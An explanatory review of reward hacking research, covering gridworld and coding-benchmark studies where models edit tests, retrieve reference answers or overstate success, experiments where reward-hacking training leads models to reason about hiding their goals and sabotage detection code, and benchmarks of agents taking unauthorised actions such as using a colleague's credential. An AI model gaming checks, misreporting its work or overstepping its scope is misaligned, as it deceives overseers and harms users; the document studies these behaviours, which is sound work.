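Training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

A simplified example shows how it works. A robot divides its day between the kitchen, the bathroom and doing nothing. A full day in the kitchen is truly worth 3 and a full day in the bathroom 2, but the proxy has these numbers the wrong way round. The robot starts out idle, and training first increases the time for each room in proportion to its proxy reward:

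| Stage of training | Kitchen | Bathroom | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| no idle time left | 40% | 60% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| end | 0% | 100% | 3 | 2 |

At first, the robot can raise both the proxy return and the true return by using its idle time. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy return only by spending less time on the kitchen and more on the bathroom, which lowers the true return.

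In general, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, where each face is a limit, such as the length of the day. Training moves through the solid roughly in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true return rises too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face, but it is less likely when the proxy and true rewards point in similar directions.

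Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small environments with randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, a designer can't use this figure to estimate how likely a carefully written proxy is to fail.

The paper also proposes a rule for stopping training early. The designer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the gain in proxy return, divided by the distance between the old and new policies in the solid, falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the cleaning example, with θ set to the actual angle, training stops as soon as the idle time runs out.

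The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle θ might start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Safety gridworlds for language models

The experiments above trained agents from scratch, whereas *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used the AI Safety Gridworlds to test language models that could already reason about a grid. The model receives the grid as text and chooses one of four moves. The prompt identifies the agent's symbol and lists its recent moves, but omits the goal, the reward and the meaning of the other symbols. Çağatan and Zhao withheld this information to make the models less likely to recognise a published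 test and imitate safe behaviour. They ran four models for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each of nine environments.

In the Absent Supervisor environment, a short route to the goal crosses a punishment square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the grid shows whether one is there. Crossing the square reduces the observed reward by 30 only if the supervisor is present, but it always reduces the hidden score by 30. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as specification gaming.

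The rules of the environment suggest a weaker reading. The short route earns 47 before any penalty, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, and Çağatan and Zhao estimate the best safe score at about 40. From these numbers one can work out what three simple policies would score on average:

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| always take the safe route | about 40 | about 40 |
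| always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| take the short route only when unsupervised | about 44 | about 29 |

GPT-5-mini's scores are closest to those of a model that always takes the short route. Such a model has a gap of 15 points even if it cannot interpret the square. It also earns less observed reward than a model that always takes the safe route, so it isn't exploiting the supervisor's absence. Çağatan and Zhao report that all four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present.

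Boat Race is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent receives a reward of 3 for entering an arrow square in the clockwise direction and −1 for every step. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones. Stepping onto an arrow square and back takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so an agent that repeats this for 50 steps earns 25 without making progress. Leike and colleagues designed the track so that full laps earn the same.

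In one episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two squares after step 36. Its written reasoning mentioned the repetition, but the loop continued. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 on the observed reward and 12.66 on the hidden score, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged 24.07 and 48.42. GPT-5-mini did worse on both measures, so its loop can't be explained as a way to earn more reward.

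Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the missing instructions caused the behaviour by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the withheld goal isn't the main cause, because the model still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without a stated goal. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models' hidden scores, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. Without the stated goal, the Instruct model's observed reward was also only −19.94, which is hard to describe as successful exploitation.

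Safe behaviour can be equally misleading. In a third environment, a square on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and a button disables the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it left the button alone and walked onto the square. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the square for an object to collect. After the shutdown, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

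### What further training did

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, using a method that compares whole attempts. Training on the reward tests reward hacking more directly, because the reward now shapes what the model does.

In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model scored −62.5 on both observed reward and hidden score before training. Afterwards, its observed reward was about 40 and its hidden score about 25, although this run stopped before training had fully settled. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. Training greatly improved the hidden score, mainly because the models learned to reach the goal, but it also opened a gap of about 15 points between the two measures. The gap is the same for both models in these rounded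 figures, although Çağatan and Zhao write that it narrows in the largest model.

The larger model's average scores are close to those of the policy that takes the short route only when unsupervised. The observed reward favours that policy, so the model may have learned it in training, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

In Boat Race, the two larger models settled into the back-and-forth loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute both results to poor exploration, since the models quickly found a rewarding strategy and never tried the safe one. They tried giving separate credit to each step, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for more random output, but none of these removed the problem.

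Better exploration could hardly have prevented the unintended behaviour, because the reward would not favour the intended policy even if the agent had tried every policy. In Boat Race, moving in loops earns the same reward as completing laps. In unsupervised episodes, the short route earns more than the safe one.

Poor exploration better explains what happened in Island Navigation, where the observed reward and hidden score are the same. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and stops the −1 reward per step. This is termination bias, and one run of the largest model escaped it by learning to reach the goal.

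The grids are very small, and Çağatan and Zhao say that researchers still need to show whether the results transfer to agents that use tools or write code. The training runs are better evidence of hacking than the untrained scores, because a model that doesn't know the reward or the goal can fail the hidden test without trying to exploit anything.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ran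 past it to the end.

The CoinRun reward was correct in both settings, since it was given only for collecting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training couldn't favour one over the other. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin scores 0, whereas the CoastRunners agent scored highly while circling. The designer can therefore detect the CoinRun failure by running the same reward function on new levels, but this check wouldn't reveal the CoastRunners failure.

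It is hard to say exactly what goal such an agent has learned. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that when the coin was in new places, a trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, and its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. To estimate how often an agent that ignores coins would miss them, the original experiment checked how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. The agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than this estimate, so the coin may have had some influence.

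The remedy is to vary the training levels so that the two goals earn different rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with different ranges of coin positions. Placing the coins at random within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. The researchers knew which two features to separate in CoinRun, but the designer of a more complex task may not know which features always occur together during training.

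*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may specify the goal imperfectly and the agent may also generalise badly from what it was taught. If CoinRun rewarded speed as well as coins, for example, an agent might learn to skip distant coins because the reward favoured speed, and to run past nearby ones because of where the coins had been in training.

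## Language models trained against tests and graders

The reward in CoinRun is reliable because the game's software always registers whether the agent has touched the coin. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is meant to make a language model's reward equally reliable by using only problems that a program can check. According to Yang and colleagues, the program usually compares the final answer with a stored one, runs the model's code against unit tests, or matches the response against a required format. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, popularised the method with its R1 model.

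Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the score is still a proxy reward, because such a check covers the outcome but not the process.

Developers use another model to grade qualities that no program can check, such as tone, and that grader can reward odd features. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that a grader built to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on outputs from the trained ones, which spread the behaviour.

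### A function that passes its tests

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They specify what the program should do on those inputs and nothing else. Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The reward is 1 if the function gives the right answer for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, and 0 otherwise. Three functions earn the full reward:

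| Function | Reward | Answer for 2032 | Answer for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400 | 1 | yes | no |
| divisible by 4 | 1 | yes | yes (wrong) |
| "yes" for 2024 and 2028, "no" for every other year | 1 | no (wrong) | no |

The middle function is a genuine but incorrect attempt at the task, while the last one only stores the expected answers. If three of the model's attempts use the middle function and one uses the stored answers, all four get a reward of 1, so their advantages are 0 and training favours none of them.

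A more thorough test suite can make this worse. If the designer adds the year 2100, the attempt with the honest mistake fails and the one with stored answers still passes. The attempt with stored answers then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each, so training now teaches the model to store answers. Adding 2032 as well would catch both faults. The designer could also hide the tests, since a model can't store answers it hasn't seen or guessed.

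In software engineering tasks, the model usually works in a directory of files that may include the tests. A model that can edit the tests, or find a correct solution elsewhere on the machine, can earn the reward without writing a working program.

### How often the tests are faulty

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a reported issue and the tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed it. The model receives the issue and the unfixed code but not the tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

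OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so correct solutions without a function of that name failed.
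- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so at least about 16% of the 500 are faulty. Choosing problems this way also makes the audit poor at finding tests that are too easy to pass, since a model would usually pass those.

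When tests reject correct solutions because they check for a detail missing from the problem description, a model can still pass by guessing or remembering that detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from a later version of the software. If such problems appear in training, the model is rewarded more for remembering these details than for its skill at solving the problem described.

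OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so both counts may be too low.

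This audit also covered tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The best models were passing 80.3% of tasks by then. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers' count, so the best model must have passed a fair number of broken tasks.

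OpenAI ran both audits, and a developer benefits from showing that its models fail because of bad tests. However, Epoch AI, an outside research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The audits cover benchmarks, which measure finished models, so they don't show how many training problems are faulty. Training problems taken from project histories in the same way could easily have the same faults, especially if they get less review than SWE-bench Verified did.

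### How often models exploit a check

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of harder AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 exploited the scoring in every run. It changed the tests or the scoring code, or found the reference answer and returned it.

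The difference between the two sets has several possible causes. On RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring program, which made a loophole easier to find. The tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software.

These figures depend on how well METR could detect exploits. To find suspicious runs, METR checked for implausibly high scores and had a second model read the transcripts, and people then reviewed the results. In a comparison on runs by an older model, the two methods together found five exploits, but the score check missed two of them and the second model missed one. The true rates may therefore be much higher.

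The boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but o3 can describe what its users want. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to exploit the scoring matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added various instructions to one task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring:

| Added instruction | Runs with such a plan |
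|---|---|
| none | 16 of 20 |
| use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 14 of 20 |

None of the instructions in the table came close to stopping the behaviour. With only 20 runs per instruction, a difference of two or three runs could easily be chance, so the table can't show that one wording is better than another.

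METR didn't train o3 on these scores, so the experiments don't show reward shaping the model's behaviour. METR infers that o3 learned the behaviour earlier, in training environments similar to METR's tests. Rogero cites a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that supports this inference. It found that when a user's instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 favoured the grader, and did so increasingly as training went on.

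The newer measurements that Rogero collects include much higher rates. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, but the measurements come from other organisations. In February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found that models commonly overstated their success and weakened the checks on their work, with severe cases in nearly 2% of the transcripts.

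These percentages can't be read as a trend, because METR's figure counts attempts, including failed ones, while Cursor's covers only successes. A human programmer might also reasonably search for an existing fix at work, although doing so on a test defeats its purpose.

How often a single model cheats can also change what a test appears to show. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if exploits counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before publication.

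More capable models don't always exploit checks more often. Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models exploited checks less.

### From exploited tests to sabotage

Cheating on a programming test does limited harm in itself, but a model rewarded for it may also learn more harmful behavior. Researchers at Anthropic studied this risk in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

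Researchers started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about how to exploit programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew were exploitable. As they expected, the model learned to exploit the tests.

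At about the same point in training, the model also began to do worse on tests for quite different kinds of misconduct. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding them and pretending to be safe. It also tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs when the researchers had it work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking. The reward had never covered any of this behaviour. Further training on human preferences with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but the misconduct persisted in more complex tasks where it acted as an agent.

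The researchers then used a method called inoculation prompting, in which they changed the description of the task but not the reward. In one version, they added a line to the training prompt telling the model to exploit the tests whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%.

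The proposed explanation is that a model learns from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. If training rewards it for cheating that the prompt doesn't permit, it becomes more like a character who cheats, and who also lies and sabotages. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it is consistent with following instructions, so the association no longer applies.

The rewarded attempts don't determine which broader rule the model learns, just as CoinRun's training levels couldn't separate "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end". If the prompt permits an exploit, using it fits both "cheat when it pays" and "do what the prompt allows", but if the prompt doesn't permit it, using it fits only the first rule. This makes the result plausible but doesn't explain why the permissive prompt steers the model so strongly towards the better rule. Rogero says the reasons for the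 method's success are poorly understood.

Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits and selected environments where the exploits worked, the experiment shows that the spread can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training. A permissive prompt also leaves the model skilled at exploiting tests. Preventing the exploits and using a wider variety of situations in the safety training also worked as remedies in the same study.

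Another group found a similar spread in models trained to imitate more than a thousand examples of harmless exploits, such as gaming a simple grading rule (*School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025). The models went on to exploit graders in new settings, and the largest one, GPT-4.1, also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This supports the general claim but isn't a replication, since the models copied examples instead of learning from a reward.

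### Misconduct that returns with the right cue

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that it may only hide the misconduct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* using emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. Researchers normally measure emergent misalignment by asking the model a few open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counting the harmful answers.

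Dubiński and colleagues showed in a simple experiment how such a measurement can miss the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 80% normal recipes and 20% fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The harmful answers weren't limited to poisonous recipes, so the model had learned to misbehave more generally when the subject was fish or the sea.

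The same thing happened with code. GPT-4o, trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat responses, gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. On three sets of bad training examples, it prevented harmful answers to the standard questions. But the harmful answers returned when the prompt contained the permissive sentence from training, a harmless sentence of a similar form, or even a sentence that meant the opposite. A developer who trains a model with "you may exploit this test" and deploys it with "you may not exploit this test" could therefore bring back the behaviour the method was meant to prevent.

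These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately. Training on text the model wrote itself and including reasoning in the examples each reduced how much misconduct returned, but neither eliminated it. The objection is therefore probably weaker for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning, but still strong enough that a clean result on standard questions isn't sufficient evidence of safety. The objection also fits Anthropic's finding that the misconduct disappeared from chat but remained in agent tasks.

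### Rewards modelled on social rules

The description of a task also affects whether a model refuses it. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) observe that laws and regulations resemble reward functions because they set measurable conditions and thresholds, and their wording only partly captures the intention behind them. The team built 72 simulated rule systems to test whether models would find the gaps during training.

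Thirty-two of the systems come from real regulations, such as a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares, but leave out later amendments that closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those planted loopholes into fictional worlds. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second model uses fixed rules to work out the plan's outcome and scores it.

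A plan earns 0 if it is malformed or breaks a rule added during training. A valid plan earns 0.5 plus a number between 0 and 1 for its rank among the other attempts, or 1 plus that number if it beats the best score so far. After each successful exploit, the software adds a rule to the prompt to close that loophole. The prompt includes no instruction to find loopholes, but plans that get around the latest rules continue to earn higher rewards.

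On the 32 historical systems, training gave the following results, compared with two methods that made the same number of attempts without training the model:

| Method | Known loopholes found | Plans that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| many separate attempts | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| repeated attempts with the new rules in the prompt | 42.81% | 79.32% |

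Training helped, but the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes. Some of them may have been in its training data, because they are documented cases that regulators have since dealt with. The planted loopholes are a better test of discovery, although the researchers wrote them with the help of a language model. All the consequences are simulated, so a plan that works in the simulation might fail with a real regulator.

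Liu and colleagues also found that models tended to refuse openly harmful requests but rarely refused when the same search was framed as an ordinary score-maximising task. Adding rules closed the simplest loopholes, but the models then learned to exploit subtler ones during training.

### What changes inside a model before it cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for warning signs inside the model. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and a direction in these numbers can correspond to a concept. The researchers had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. Some of the tasks went well and some went badly, but none of the stories involved cheating. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story is a direction they call "task badness".

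They then ran Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict each other and the instructions forbid changing them, so an honest run ends with the model reporting failure. In runs that ended in cheating, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In honest runs, it rose by only 0.2 points. After the edit in cheating runs, it fell nearly to the level of runs on solvable tasks.

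The rise is informative but would not reliably warn of cheating. In a random pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run has the larger rise 77% of the time. No fixed level separates cheating runs from honest ones, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs began cheating.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers subtracted it from the activations while the model worked. On one task, this had a large effect:

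| Amount subtracted, relative to the activations' size | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 39% |
| 0.375 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At 0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible but kept submitting honest attempts for longer. A random direction of the same size made no difference. The 0% in the last row is misleading, because in 13 of 20 runs the model reported that the failing test had passed. Since it believed this, it had no reason to cheat.

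On a second task, adding the direction raised the share of runs that involved cheating from 41% to 87%. These changes to the activations are about ten times as large as the natural rise, so task badness probably explains only part of the cheating in normal runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that similar pressure may have contributed to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, but they didn't study the models involved.

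The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was equally high in runs that failed honestly and in runs that cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting it reduced cheating on an ImpossibleBench task from 42% to 20%, but had no effect on a second benchmark, where cheating meant copying a competitor's work. The instructions for that benchmark didn't make clear whether the model was allowed to open the file, and its reasoning didn't clearly show that it considered opening it wrong.

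## Actions an AI agent takes beyond its assigned task

A model that opens a competitor's file may be cheating or just using the material it was given, depending on its scope, the set of actions that whoever assigned the task has authorised. A reward for the outcome doesn't account for scope. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a coding agent whose user wants it to open a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. The server rejects the agent's own credential, but a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. A grader that checks only whether the pull request exists would give 1 to an agent that uses the colleague's credential and 0 to one that stops and reports the problem.

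Suppose a developer trained a model with this grader, and one of four attempts used the colleague's credential while the other three stopped. Training would make using the credential more likely and stopping less likely, so it would discourage staying within scope. The developer could add a penalty for using other people's credentials, but would have to anticipate every other out-of-scope action to penalize it too. For actions the developer didn't anticipate, the agent has to infer its scope from the instruction and the situation.

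An agent can overstep its task in several ways. It may do something the task doesn't need. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited three files when the user had only asked why the code handled a failure silently. An agent may also do something the instruction forbids, perhaps because it can't finish otherwise. Or it may do what the user asked but change something nobody mentioned, like the gridworld agent that pushes a box into a corner on its way to the goal. Such side effects are hard to rule out in an instruction because the user may not think of them.

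### A penalty for side effects

Some researchers have looked for a penalty that covers side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an action for making other states harder to reach. They compare the state s after the action with the state s′ that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

d = average over all states x of max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x))

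R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls as the number of steps needed increases, and is 0 if x is out of reach. The agent maximises r − βd, where d is the penalty and β is its weight.

In the simplest version, R is 1 for every state the agent can still reach, however far away. If pushing the box into the corner puts 60% of all states out of reach, the direct route scores 45 − 0.6β instead of 45. The longer route, which leaves the box movable, still scores 43, so the agent takes it if β is above about 3.3.

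The main weakness of a penalty on lost options is that it doesn't depend on whether the agent had permission. It counts all states equally, so permanently deleting files at the user's request can incur the same penalty as deleting files the user wanted to keep. Reading a private file may incur no penalty, because every file is still there afterwards. The method also needs an estimate of which states the agent can reach from which others, which is feasible on a small grid but very hard on a computer with internet access.

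### When the only way to finish is out of scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents respect a stated limit, using 30 simulated security tests of web applications. Each test contains a secret code that the agent can obtain only by violating the stated scope. In one test, the agent has an ordinary helpdesk account and has to check whether it can read a code in a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket but may not change who owns it. Trying to open the ticket fails. The agent could get access by reassigning the ticket to itself, but an agent that respects the scope has to stop without the code.

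Eight models attempted every task three times with no restriction, which measures capability, and six times with one. In the restricted runs, handing in the code proves a violation. Another model read the transcripts of the remaining runs, since an agent can break the scope and still not hand in the code. Four of the models had these results:

| Model | Success without a restriction | Proven violations | Restricted runs with no violation found |
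|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% |

Opus was more capable than Sonnet and went beyond its assigned task much less often. Trinity's low rate of violations is harder to interpret, because a weak model may fail to find the forbidden route.

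Of the 1,440 restricted runs, 227 had proven violations, and the judging model flagged another 331. In 46 of those 331, the agent had obtained the code but didn't hand it in. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had gone out of scope and then look for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. Together, the proven and flagged violations make up 39% of runs, but this is probably too high, because an expert who checked 50 of the judging model's positive verdicts agreed with only 36. If the same share of all 331 flagged runs were violations, the total would be about 32%.

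These rates also come from tasks that the agent can't complete honestly, which puts it under as much pressure as possible. The format resembles a hacking contest, so a model may infer that it is being tested, and it is unclear whether this makes it more or less careful.

### Everyday tasks with a permitted route

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues present a benchmark that removes this pressure. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task has a permitted way to finish and at least one specific action that the user didn't authorise. For example, a user who wants help with a programming error may let the agent consult a forum but not post there in the user's name.

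Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within scope. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.1% at high effort and 19.3% at low effort). The benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so these rates exclude any others.

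Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed mainly in one respect. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the unauthorised action would do direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the task's materials (17.6%). A benchmark that tests only for harm or attacks would therefore miss many cases of overstepping.

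Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% of runs by agents that didn't. The researchers didn't control which agents asked, so some of this gap may reflect the kinds of task in which agents ask. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, and real people are less strict. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group of 35 wrote rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask or must never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excessive actions in this group, 148 went through, including 133 that participants had approved.

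### When a summary leaves out the restriction

An agent on a long task may lose a restriction it received at the start. Agent software often replaces the early part of a long history with a summary, and a summary of progress can easily leave out what the agent must not do. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such omissions. In one simulated task, the agent prepares to return a faulty service to its previous version but must wait for the release owner's approval, and the summary keeps the goal but omits the need for approval.

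In the first experiment, five models worked on six kinds of task. The researchers varied whether the agent could see the restriction and whether it had a tool that could break it. A permitted course of action was always available. The share of runs with an unauthorised effect was:

| | No tool that could break the restriction | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction visible | 0% | 9% |
| Restriction left out | 0% | 55% |

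The right-hand column is more informative than the zeros, which are expected because an agent can't cause a forbidden effect without the means. On ten other kinds of task, the rate was 62% without the restriction and 0% with it.

Ying and colleagues then used four of those ten tasks, all with high violation rates, to test whether shortening the history itself caused the violations. There were no violations with the full history or with a summary that kept the restriction, but the rate was 87% with a summary that omitted it. The violations were therefore caused by omitting the restriction rather than by shortening the history.

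The researchers removed the restriction on purpose, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often real summaries cause violations. The agent no longer had the instruction, so it is hard to call this disobedience, though a careful employee might still ask before changing a live service. Violation rates on the ten tasks ranged from 30% to 92% across models.

### Inferring a limit or responding to its wording

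If agents depend on explicit restrictions, a benchmark that states the scope in the prompt may make them look more careful than they are. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using harmless requests such as tidying up a folder. The folder might contain temporary files, which the agent should delete, and an old file with the only copy of some important passwords, which it should leave alone. They wrote 76 such scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included text stating what the user had consented to.

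They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three different models. The share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action was:

| Model | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of the 76 scenarios) comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model that Anthropic didn't make. The rise is a little smaller with Anthropic's own model.

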